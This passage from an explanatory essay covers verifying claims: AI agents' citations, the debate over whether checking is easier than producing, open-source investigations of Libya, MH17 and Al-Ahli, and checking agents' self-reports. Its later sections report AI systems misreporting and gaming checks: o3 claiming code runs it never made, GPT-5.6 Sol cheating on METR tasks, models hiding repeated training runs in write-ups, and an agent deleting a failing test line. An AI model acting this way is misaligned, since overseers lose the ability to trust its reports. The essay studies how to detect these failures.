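2. Open it and find the passage about the 123 libraries.
3. Compare the passage with the agent's sentence, including any limits or hedges.
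4. Look for the original source, and for any later correction or retraction.

This citation passes the first two steps and fails the third. The article exists and the number is right, but EconoTimes states that the guarantee does not rule out other bugs in the libraries. A checker who only confirms that links work would miss the error, and one who searches the page for "123" might miss it too.

If the agent had reported the limits correctly, the citation would have passed, and the overseer would know that EconoTimes published the statement but not whether it was true. To check that, she could read Anthropic's own post and the published proofs, and rerun some of the proofs. With a newspaper report of a phone call, there may be nothing to rerun, so even a perfect citation would leave the call unchecked. Checking a report's citations also won't reveal sources that the agent found but left out.

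### Finding an answer and checking it

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* measured the gap between finding an answer and checking it. The gap is wide on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions whose answers are somewhere on the web. One question asks for a video game released in 1992, in a series whose first game appeared in a famous record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. A searcher has thousands of games to consider, while a checker given one title only has to look up whether it meets each condition.

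The table gives each model's average number of calls to its search tool. GAIA is a set of mostly easier questions.

| Model and questions | Calls to find an answer | Calls to check it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp | 75.3 | 18.0 |
| GLM-4.5 on GAIA | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| K2 on BrowseComp | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| K2 on GAIA | 6.2 | 5.8 |

GLM-4.5 needed about a quarter as many calls to check an answer on BrowseComp as to find one, but checking saved K2 almost no calls on GAIA. When the first search leads straight to the answer, checking it means doing much the same search again.

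The saving was useful in practice. With eight attempts at each question and a majority vote, GLM-4.5 got 35.7% right. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more calls per question and increased accuracy to 40.8%. Using the model to check the original eight attempts took only about 100 more calls and increased accuracy to 45%, so more than half of the final answers were still wrong. The table measures effort, not accuracy, and BrowseComp's questions come with neat lists of conditions that most real questions lack.

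### Preparing the check in advance

How soon Wei's answer keys and test cases repay the work of preparing them depends on how often the overseer uses them. If it takes F minutes to prepare a set of tests, c minutes to run them, and m minutes to check each result by hand, then preparation saves time once the number of results exceeds

F ÷ (m − c)

Suppose the wholesaler keeps asking the agent to improve a program that reads invoices. Checking each new version by hand takes 30 minutes. If she first spends three hours making an answer key from 50 old invoices and their correct totals, each check takes one minute. The answer key saves time overall from the seventh version on, since 180 ÷ 29 is about 6.2. For citations, she could require the agent to quote the exact supporting passage from every source, which would replace most of the searching with a text match.

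The same is true of proofs, on a larger scale. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, or about 250 for each of the roughly 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those trusted lines contain the specifications and a formal description of how the processor executes instructions, which can be reused for other programs.

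Those trusted lines need careful human reading. The cryptography company Succinct found in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that preparing the definitions and theorem statements was the main human bottleneck, and harder than writing the proofs. Most of the time went on revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them. Every later check also repeats any mistake made at this stage. If the wholesaler copied one total wrongly into her answer key, she will reject good versions of the program until she notices.

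### Is checking generally easier than producing?

People who hope to hand difficult work to AI systems, including AI safety research, often rely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that this holds in general. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended a version of it, and the two debated it online.

The halting problem is one of the disputed examples. It is easy to write a program that never stops, such as a loop with no exit, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Christiano replies that an overseer doesn't face every possible program, because she can ask for one whose behaviour is obvious and send back anything she can't follow. This answers the objection from the theorem, but a programmer could still try to deceive her with code that only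 looks obvious. Christiano expects that someone else could then point out the trick.

Security is a harder case for Christiano, because an attacker can concentrate on planting one flaw in a million-line program while the defender has to protect all of it. Christiano accepts that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But once somebody points to a flaw, confirming it is usually easy, and a sceptic can ask for a working attack as proof. The overseer could therefore have a second AI system search for flaws and check only the ones it reports.

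Another participant objected that this procedure confirms flaws one at a time and never shows that none remain. The objection has some force. If a program has ten flaws and the search finds each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and an attacker may need only one missed flaw. A deliberately hidden flaw will probably be harder to find than the rest.

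Wentworth also argues that the shortage of known flaws that resist checking is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano answers that researchers can look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and can study fields where the truth comes out later. He had looked at winning entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth offers jury trials as a counterexample, since juries are unreliable even though opposing lawyers point out each other's errors. But juries may also go wrong because they misunderstand or ignore their instructions.

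Evidence from 2026 supports Christiano's claim about confirming specific flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. The other 21,119 had received no outside review, which Anthropic attributed to a shortage of people. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Each check was feasible, but there were far too many of them. These figures also can't show how many flaws the model missed.

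The error in the 1986 group theory proof went uncorrected in print for decades, as Wentworth would expect, and a single counterexample was then enough to show that the step was wrong, as Christiano would expect.

Wentworth's examples show that checking something is not always easier than producing it. Christiano's reply shows that delegation requires only that an overseer with capable assistants can recognise a flaw when one of them finds it. Neither argument establishes how likely the assistants are to find a flaw that a capable system has tried to hide. A machine-checked proof avoids the search for flaws because it covers every line, but only for properties that someone has managed to state.

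Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy. Wentworth points to household products with defects their owners never noticed. A defender of Christiano's view replied that this matters only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing what is wrong with the old one. The reply is fair as a comparison, but the owner still has a defective refrigerator. Similarly, an overseer who misses defects in a piece of work still accepts defective work, even if doing it herself would have been harder.

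### Checks that nobody ran

Even an easy check helps only if someone does it. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. That answer wasn't corroboration, because it came from the same source as the citation. A search of a legal database would have shown within minutes that the decisions didn't exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

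In 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government that cited non-existent academic work and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors after the government published the report.

Such filings continued after the publicity around *Mata*. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, and by the end of 2025 it contained more than 500. It includes only cases where a judge addressed the problem, so it omits invented citations that neither the court nor the opposing lawyers looked up.

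## Checking events from the traces they leave

A lawyer can expose an invented court decision by searching a database, but no database lists who fired every rocket. Anyone who wants to know has to work from traces, and open-source investigators have a settled procedure for doing so. The *Berkeley Protocol* divides an investigation into six phases, from the first online search to the final analysis. OHCHR expects investigators to go through the phases repeatedly, because each discovery raises new questions. For a single video or photograph, the core of the work is as follows:

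1. Preserve the item, so that it can't vanish or change.
2. Find the earliest copy and, if possible, whoever made it.
3. Establish the place from landmarks.
4. Establish the time from shadows, weather or records.
5. Look for corroboration from sources that don't depend on the item.
6. State what remains unknown.

Investigators first preserve online evidence because it can disappear. Platforms often remove graphic videos, including those that record crimes, and people delete their own posts. At a minimum, OHCHR asks investigators to record the web address, save the page's source code and capture the whole page with the date and time. They should also compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. A matching hash years later therefore shows that nobody has altered the file since the investigator saved it, but not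 whether anyone altered it before then.

Finding an earlier copy of a video can settle whether it shows a particular event. After an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, many people watched a video that supposedly showed the blast, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that it had been online since 2022. Failing to find an earlier copy proves much less. OHCHR recommends the phrase "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted the real first copy or shared it only in private messages. Early copies are also better evidence. In CJR's 2026 set of interviews, *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, Malachy Browne, who leads visual investigations at the New York Times, explains that later copies can have a different frame rate, so an investigator who works from one can miss a detonation.

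### Finding an execution site in Libya

In July 2017 a member of the Libyan National Army, an armed force based in the east of the country, posted a video of his brigade shooting 20 prisoners. He didn't disclose the place, and the camera mostly showed scrubby desert. Bellingcat, a group of investigators who specialise in open sources, found the spot like this:

1. The brigade operated around Benghazi, Libya's second-largest city, so they began there.
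2. The prisoners cast long shadows. The sun was therefore low, and the camera faced one of two directions, depending on whether it was early morning or late afternoon.
3. A Twitter user thought the sand looked like that in the south-west of the city. Half-built buildings at the edge of a few frames also fitted that district, where the civil war had halted construction.
4. Rumours placed fighters in one particular group of unfinished buildings. On satellite images, the investigators looked for a point near it from which a camera would see the fence, a building and some large shrubs in the same arrangement as in the video.
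5. They found one, and a newer satellite image of that point showed fifteen dark stains on the sand, apparently blood.

The sand and the rumours were weak clues that the investigators used only to decide where to look. Either could have been wrong, but a bad guess would have failed at the fourth step. The match is much stronger evidence, and anyone with the coordinates can check it far more quickly than Bellingcat found it. The stains are corroboration because the satellite's pictures don't depend on the man who posted the video.

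The shadows also helped with the time. On level ground, the sun's angle above the horizon follows from

tan(angle of the sun) = height of an object ÷ length of its shadow

If a man's shadow is twice as long as he is tall, the tangent of the sun's elevation is 0.5, so the sun is about 27° above the horizon. In Benghazi in mid-July this happens at about 8:00 and again at about 17:30. Morning shadows point west and afternoon shadows point east, so an investigator who has matched the landscape to a map can tell which time is right. The method needs a rough date, because the sun's path changes with the seasons. Satellite images can supply one. If the stains are missing from one image and present in the next, the shooting happened between the two.

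Timestamps are easier to read than shadows but also easier to get wrong. After the Al-Ahli explosion, Israel's official X account posted a video that it said showed a Palestinian rocket causing the blast. According to Michigan Public, the account removed the video after a New York Times journalist pointed out that its timestamp was well after the explosion.

To corroborate a claim, investigators have to check that their sources are independent of each other. Ten news sites that repeat one anonymous post count as one source, a problem that OHCHR calls circular reporting. Investigators should report their method in enough detail for others to repeat it, along with any evidence against their conclusion and any gaps that could change it.

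In the Libyan case, the biggest unresolved question was who was responsible. The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the brigade's commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, in August 2017, relying heavily on videos of this kind. Gunmen killed him in Benghazi in March 2021, so no court ever decided whether he was guilty.

### Questions that take longer to answer

Browne told the Reuters Institute that his team first asks whether an event happened, then what exactly happened, and then who carried it out. Investigators tend to find the answers in that order. They can often work out the place and time from a picture, using public maps and tables of the sun's position. To establish who did it, they usually need weapon fragments, military records or intercepted calls, and the people who hold these may be suspects.

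Intent can take even longer to establish, because a video of a missile launch doesn't show what the crew thought they were aiming at. Evidence of intent sometimes comes from a pattern across many events. In 2019 Browne read a Red Crescent post reporting that air strikes in Syria had hit a medical facility or ambulance once every 29 hours for five weeks, which is about 29 strikes. A single strike could easily be a mistake, but that many are harder to explain that way, and the post led to a long investigation.

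A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The inquiry took more than eight years to reach a verdict.

| Date | Time since the crash | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Days | Open-source researchers match pictures of a Buk missile launcher to streets in towns held by pro-Russian separatists |
| November 2014 | 4 months | Bellingcat traces the launcher to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk |
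| October 2015 | 15 months | The Dutch Safety Board concludes that a Buk missile brought down the aircraft, and gives a launch area of 320 square kilometres |
| September 2016 | 2 years 2 months | An international team of police and prosecutors identifies the launch site as farmland near Pervomaiskyi |
| May 2018 | 3 years 10 months | The team announces that the launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade |
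| June 2019 | 4 years 11 months | The team names four suspects |
| November 2022 | 8 years 4 months | A Dutch court convicts three of them of murder in their absence and acquits the fourth |
| February 2023 | 8 years 7 months | The team suspends its inquiry without having identified the crew that fired the missile |
| July 2025 | 11 years | The European Court of Human Rights holds Russia responsible |

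Bellingcat named the right brigade three and a half years before the official team did. Much of that delay arose because prosecutors need evidence that will survive a challenge in court. The Dutch judges accepted that the aim had probably been to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft. They still convicted the three men, because the men had no legal right to shoot down any aircraft, so the court did not need to establish exactly what the crew believed.

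### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, where many people were sheltering from Israeli air strikes. Gaza's health ministry blamed Israel and counted 471 dead. The Israeli military blamed a misfired rocket from the militant group Islamic Jihad, which denied responsibility. By the next day, the US government had also said Israel was not to blame, according to Michigan Public's *Here's the available evidence of what happened at Al Ahli Arab Hospital* (2023). The US government cited overhead imagery, intercepted communications and open sources, so outsiders could examine only part of its evidence.

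Videos soon established the place and time. Human Rights Watch (2023) traced one to a point 160 metres from the hospital. The video records the sound of something approaching and then a large fireball, but doesn't show where the object came from. The death toll also remained uncertain. The director of the hospital that received the victims put it at about 250, and US officials estimated 100 to 300.

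To establish the cause, investigators examined a live Al Jazeera broadcast that showed a projectile climbing over the dark city, changing direction and exploding eight seconds before the hospital blast. Israeli officials said this projectile was the rocket that failed. Associated Press' *Rocket from Gaza most likely caused hospital explosion* reported that half a dozen experts had reviewed its analysis and agreed that a rocket from Gaza had veered off and broken up. At CNN, Murphy, Polglase and colleagues at first interpreted the footage similarly in *Forensic analysis of images and videos suggests rocket caused Gaza hospital blast*.

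But one camera gives only the direction of a distant light, not how far away it is. Two researchers on X combined the footage with other videos and worked out that the projectile had come from Israel. The New York Times and the Washington Post reached the same conclusion. Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation*, from a research agency at the University of London, explains how to do this with two cameras, in this case a phone in Gaza City and a fixed camera in Tel Aviv:

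1. Place both cameras in a three-dimensional model of the area.
2. Use the city's lights as fixed points to remove the phone's shaking.
3. For each frame, draw a line from each camera towards the missile. The missile is where the two lines cross.
4. Join these points to get its path.

The path began outside Gaza, near a known Israeli air-defence site, and turned twice in mid-air, which a guided interceptor can do but an unguided rocket can't. It ended in an explosion 5 kilometres up and 5.7 kilometres from the hospital. Without air resistance, an object dropped from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to land, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 5 kilometres that is about 32 seconds, but the hospital blast came eight seconds after the mid-air explosion. Debris thrown downwards would land sooner, but to cover 5.7 kilometres in eight seconds it would need an average speed of more than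 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound.

Not everyone accepted this reading. In The Washington Post's *A barrage and a midair explosion* (2023), the defence analyst Justin Bronk wrote that the footage fitted a rocket whose steering had failed before it broke up. But the Associated Press and CNN both dropped the video from their case. Biesecker's *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion* and Xiong, Melwani and colleagues' *Revisiting a key video used to assess the Gaza hospital blast* still concluded that a rocket from Gaza was the likely cause. Keeping the conclusion can be reasonable when other evidence supports it, but losing a key piece should lower confidence. The agreement among the Associated Press's experts had also been weaker evidence than it seemed, because they were judging an analysis built on the same video and could all make the same mistake.

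The crater was the best evidence against a large bomb. Human Rights Watch measured it from photographs as about 90 by 60 centimetres and at most 40 centimetres deep. Marc Garlasco, a former UN war crimes investigator, told CNN that even the smallest bomb of one guided type Israel uses leaves a three-metre crater. The crater doesn't rule out every Israeli weapon, since some missiles are much smaller than these bombs. Some of those missiles are packed with ready-made fragments that leave a regular pattern, and Human Rights Watch noted that the marks around the crater lacked that pattern. It also found the fire damage to parked cars consistent with burning rocket fuel.

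Forensic Architecture disputes Israel's claim that unspent rocket fuel caused the fire. Palestinian fighters had launched a barrage from roughly 5 kilometres south-west of the hospital about 43 seconds before the blast. The agency tracked the 17 visible rockets and found that all stopped burning in flight, at similar speeds and after similar distances. If they had used up their fuel, unspent fuel from one of them can't have caused the fire. This weakens Israel's account but doesn't rule out a rocket. An explosives specialist told CNN that shrapnel had probably ignited fuel in the cars, which would produce a large fire even if the rocket's own fuel was gone. The timing doesn't rule out a rocket either. To reach the hospital in that time, a rocket needed to average only about 116 metres per second, and the tracked rockets reached at least 500.

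Analysts also disagreed about the sound and ground markings. DW's *Gaza hospital blast* (2023) reports that Earshot, a group that investigates audio recordings, studied how the projectile's pitch changed as it flew past and concluded that it came from the east. An acoustics expert whom Murphy and colleagues consulted found no information about direction in the recording. The scorch marks would fit a rocket from the south-west or an artillery shell from the north-east, so investigators would need to know the weapon before using the marks to find the direction.

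Fragments of the weapon could have identified it. Photographs show a Gaza police explosives unit at the crater that evening, and a witness told Human Rights Watch that interior ministry staff took all the shrapnel. A Hamas official promised that the world would soon see it. Another later said that the missile had dissolved "like salt in the water". More than a month after the explosion, the authorities hadn't produced any shrapnel. Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapon was apparently a rocket of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use, but did not determine who had launched it. Forensic Architecture considers the cause unresolved.

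Browne called the episode disappointing because newsrooms had analysed the same material and reached different conclusions. They had little trouble establishing where and when the event happened, but they disagreed about the weapon and who fired it. The footage didn't show either, and some newsrooms had relied on a video of something else to identify them.

### A real item can still support a false claim

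Israel also released a recording in which two men, supposedly members of Hamas, attribute the explosion to an Islamic Jihad rocket. Earshot concluded that someone had recorded the two voices separately and edited them together, and that the recording was therefore not credible evidence. But intercepted phone calls are sometimes stored with each speaker on a separate channel, so separately recorded voices alone don't prove a forgery. Even if the recording had passed every test, the overseer would know only that two men had blamed Islamic Jihad, not whether they had seen the launch or were repeating a rumour.

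Photographs raise the same problem. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a picture of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Authentication can establish that someone took the photograph with a real camera, but not that the metal came from an Iranian missile or that the missile fell there that day. New York Times reporters consulted weapons experts to check those two claims.

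Some news organisations hope to make the first part easier with C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a file came from. A compatible camera attaches a signed record to each picture, and editing software adds its changes to the record. A valid record can show which camera took the picture and how people edited it, but a signed photograph of a staged scene would have a valid record too.

A missing C2PA record proves little about a picture. Schellmann and colleagues describe a newsroom whose publishing software strips the record from every picture before readers see it, and social media platforms routinely remove such data. In a companion article, *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) report that news organisations give some photographers in hostile places cameras without C2PA, in case the data helps someone track them. Pictures taken in dangerous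 places can therefore look less trustworthy because they lack a record.

The strike on Borhan Street, in Tehran's Tajirish district, was certain, but a June 2025 video of it was disputed. The clip, apparently a recording of a security camera's screen, shows an attack on a six-storey apartment building, with damaged cars and burst water pipes. One investigator worked out the precise coordinates of two strikes. The Reuters Institute article, by staff of the human rights group WITNESS, explains why detection specialists still had doubts. Parts of the frame were blurred, which could mean someone had used AI to fill them in, and the blast seemed to affect motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally.

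Filming a screen also degrades the picture, which could hide tampering or create blurring that looks like tampering, so neither group had a decisive test. Matching the street was good evidence of where the scene was set, but a forgery made from real footage of the street would show the same landmarks. An investigator could report the strike as confirmed and the video as unverified. She should be most careful with details that appear only in the video, such as the number of people near the explosion.

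### Does generated media make traces weaker evidence?

When fakes are easy to make, a convincing video is more likely to exist for an event that never happened. Suppose such a video turns up for 60% of real strikes and 1% of made-up ones. A video is then 60 times as likely if the strike was real, so an investigator who began with even odds should end up about 98% sure. If easier faking raises the 1% to 10%, the ratio falls to 6 and her confidence should fall to about 86%. These numbers are invented, but a single video becomes weaker evidence whenever fakes become more common.

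Three independent videos would restore her confidence. Each multiplies the odds by 6, so together they multiply the odds by 216 and raise her confidence above 99%. Three videos from one forger wouldn't multiply the odds this way, because whoever faked the first could fake the others.

Recent accounts suggest that partial fakes are a particular problem. In CJR, the investigator Henk van Ess describes photographs that are 99% real, in which someone has changed only a detail such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. Such a photograph passes every check of place and time, but the altered badge makes the wrong army appear responsible. Krishna Karra, who reports on satellite imagery for Bloomberg News, recalls that during the Iran conflict a Chinese company published images that were partly AI-enhanced or recoloured versions of another firm's pictures. In July 2026 Google added an image generator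 to Google Earth that could make fake satellite images, but soon withdrew it after an outcry.

Genuine material has also become harder to get in some places. Planet Labs, a satellite company, stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. Alison Killing of the Financial Times says the supply of footage dropped sharply in Gaza and Iran compared with Syria and Ukraine, partly because people who commit abuses have learned what investigators can do with video. Hadi Al Khatib, who founded the Syrian Archive, instead describes a great deal of material from Palestine. He also describes heavy censorship there, and so many incidents in a small area that they are hard to tell apart. In either case, an investigator may struggle to find a second independent recording of the same event.

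Detection software is better at exposing fake images than at confirming real ones. In July 2026 a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online, and detection tools identified it because the image generator had embedded an invisible watermark. A few days later his office released an authentic photograph. Some tools found no sign of AI in it and others reported a low probability, but Schellmann and Kshirsagar note that none could prove it was genuine. The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a picture is real. Imogen Piper, a visual forensics reporter at the Washington Post, therefore worries more about convincing people that real footage is real than about exposing fakes. Anyone can easily dismiss an authentic video as AI-generated.

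The practitioners mostly respond by relying less on any single picture. Piper works with reporters on the ground who can corroborate what a video seems to show. Forensic Architecture now interviews more witnesses and reconstructs events with them. Karra analyses long series of satellite images statistically, so a forger gains less from doctoring one image. Van Ess combines detection software with traditional detective work and expects either one to fail on its own. The WITNESS authors want people who know the local language and politics to lead investigations, because they are more likely to notice a wrong detail. They also want investigators to publish every step so others can repeat it.

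These methods can work, but they take more time and money than matching a skyline, and some require access to the place. The supporting evidence can also be faked. Schellmann and colleagues point out that AI can now imitate an organisation's website or an expert's voice on the phone, so investigators may have to verify those sources too. The Reuters Institute article said that wholly generated videos able to survive careful geolocation were not yet widespread, but that this was unlikely to last. It also noted that major newsrooms had already accepted a fabricated video of a real event, Israel's strike on Evin Prison.

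Generated media has therefore made a lone video much weaker evidence, but it has done less to weaken event claims backed by several kinds of trace from people who couldn't have coordinated. The Libyan stains would still be good evidence today, as long as the investigator got the image directly from the satellite company.

### Testing AI systems as image checkers

Overseers who hand some of this work to AI may get wrong answers. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten news photographs by professional photojournalists. It asked whether each was real, and where, when and by whom it was taken. A fact-checker could find all of this fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, got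 the place, date and photographer right. The best model, GPT-5, was right just over a quarter of the time.

Most of the chatbots seemed to describe the picture in words and then search for those words. Many photographs fit the same description, and one misleading clue could make the rest of the search go wrong. Grok mistook a flood in Valencia for one in Venice, Italy, because the photograph showed a shirt with "Venice Beach" on it. Every model also called at least one real photograph AI-generated. GPT-5 did so for a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza, on the grounds that such a striking scene would have been published and it couldn't find the image in the press. That inference would have been fair if it had searched thoroughly.

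Bellingcat tested only geolocation, which means working out where a photograph was taken, and mostly used photographs with no published copies that could help. In June 2025 its researchers gave AI models 25 of their own holiday photographs and scored the answers from 0 to 10. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored highest, ahead of Google Lens, a standard image search tool. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a second trial two months later, with newer models and 20 of the same photographs. The other five were left out because Bellingcat had since published them. Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to recognise the Dutch town of Noordwijk from a picture of a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel. The newest GPT-5 versions placed that scene in France, and GPT-5 did worse overall than the older o4-mini-high.

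The two tests measure different skills. A model can be good at suggesting where a picture might have been taken, which an investigator can check against a map, and still be poor at establishing who took it and when. WITNESS also found that models could agree too readily. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the testers asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini confirmed it and added invented details. In another test, they edited a picture of a burned-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, to make it look intact and gave it a date three months after the fire. Gemini accepted the date until they asked whether the building still looked like that.

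All these results concern models from 2025, which developers have since replaced several times, so the scores don't show how well the systems of late 2026 perform. Bellingcat's ranking changed within two months, and not always for the better. An overseer who wants a current figure can run a small trial with photographs whose origins she knows, preferably unpublished ones that a model can't look up. She should include some leading questions, and also some altered pictures, because a tool that calls everything genuine would otherwise score well.

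She should also check how the model reached its answers. When the Tow Center showed Microsoft's Copilot a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot replied that "John Smith" had taken it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. It also claimed to have read the camera data embedded in the file, run three reverse image searches and consulted US copyright records. The file contained no camera data, and Copilot had made up the searches and the copyright check.

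## Checking what an AI agent says it did

Copilot's description of its searches was part of a self-report, an AI system's own account of what it did, saw or found. Most agents end a task by writing one, usually more believable than Copilot's. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has changed the program that reads her invoices and writes, "I ran the tests and they passed." This is a claim about an event she didn't observe, even though she has the program and the tests. Her files could be the same whether the agent ran all the tests on the current version, tested an earlier version, ran half the tests or ran none.

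Recording the run gives her something to inspect. A useful record contains the exact command, the hash of the program version, the full output, the time, and the exit code, which is a number the program returns when it finishes, normally zero if nothing failed. She can then check a slightly different claim, one about an artifact: "The record contains a complete test run on this version, with no failures." How far she can trust that the run took place as recorded still depends on who could have written the record.

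With such records, she can check the agent's report like this:

1. List every action the report mentions.
2. Look for each one in the record of actions, where the software around the agent logs its commands and the results that came back.
3. Read the record in the other direction, looking for actions that the report leaves out, such as failed runs or a change to one of the tests.
4. Rerun what can be rerun, on a machine the agent can't alter.
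5. Where an action involved someone else, ask them for their own record. This could be the company that runs the mail server, the supplier or a laboratory.

The third step is easy to forget. If the agent made a failing test pass by deleting the line that failed, its claim "I ran the tests and they passed" is true, and the second step will confirm it.

Rerunning the tests shows that they pass now, but not that the agent ran them on Tuesday. Often the wholesaler only needs to know whether the program works, so the rerun is enough. Whether the agent ran the tests on Tuesday matters if she is deciding how far to trust its other claims, including those she can't check.

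### Who wrote the record, and who chose it

A test log that the agent wrote is a self-report, like its log of the call to the supplier. Results that the testing service sends directly to the wholesaler are stronger evidence.

The agent also shouldn't choose which records she sees. Some tests give different results from one run to the next, perhaps because they depend on how fast the machine responds. If a faulty program passes such a test 30% of the time, an agent that runs it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The agent could attach only the log of that pass, which would be authentic, so the wholesaler needs all ten logs. Numbering the runs automatically helps, because if the agent submits run 10, she knows to ask for the other nine.

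Reading every record by hand soon becomes impractical. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce for searching large numbers of transcripts. Transcripts are step-by-step records of what AI systems wrote and did. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and Docent turns the description into a detailed rubric for deciding whether a transcript contains that behaviour. For example, an overseer could search for cases where an agent reports a test it never ran. People can review the rubric before relying on it, which takes much less time than reviewing the transcripts.

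### False and incomplete self-reports

In April 2025, Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model. The model had no way to run code, yet it repeatedly claimed to have run code, in one case on a MacBook Pro outside the chat. When a user asked for a random prime number, it claimed to have generated one with a Python program and tested it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. The user then asked for the original number, and the model replied that it had closed the program and lost the number.

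The model had no tool that could have done what it described, so no log was needed to show that these reports were false. Comparing a report with the list of tools the agent had is probably the easiest check. The testers could also check whether the number was prime, but even if it had been, that would not have shown that the model had tested it. Transluce was looking for failures of this kind, so its examples don't show how common they were in ordinary use.

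Agents in 2026 usually can run code, and independent testers now also have to look for results that an agent obtained by breaking the rules of the task. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model had cheated:

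| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

Counting every pass as a success would have given the model a time horizon at least 24 times as long as METR's standard method gives. METR warned that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in other settings. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that OpenAI, in the system card describing its tests of the model, also acknowledged that the model sometimes cheats.

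Developers have tried to improve the self-reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method that trains a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests for hallucination (inventing facts). The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases it confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened, which means about 22% of its confessions were false.

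An overseer could use confessions like these to decide which records to read first. But they are still self-reports, and a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. If the wholesaler's agent misreads "2 failed" as "2 skipped", it will report that the tests passed.

### Research write-ups that overstate their results

A research paper is a long self-report, and it can mislead even when almost every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a new method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

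Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of its improvement. Owen and Bye reduced this to 15% after allowing for slower training and excluding gains that didn't come from Sol's method. Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up, but its technique produced none.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so scores vary between runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical one, even if the new method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved partway through training). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures,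 and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

The write-ups also made the methods seem newer than they were. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that Epoch tested separately, had probably seen the human paper during training. It never mentioned that paper's method, but the record of its actions shows that it searched for the method's name in the code it had been given.

Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They tested only a few models on one research problem, so the results don't show how often such write-ups mislead. The results do show that an overseer should ask for the transcripts, because the number of training runs was recorded there and couldn't be worked out from the papers alone. A few fresh runs, with the number fixed in advance, would also have removed most of the false gain.

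### Reviewing research with and without the logs

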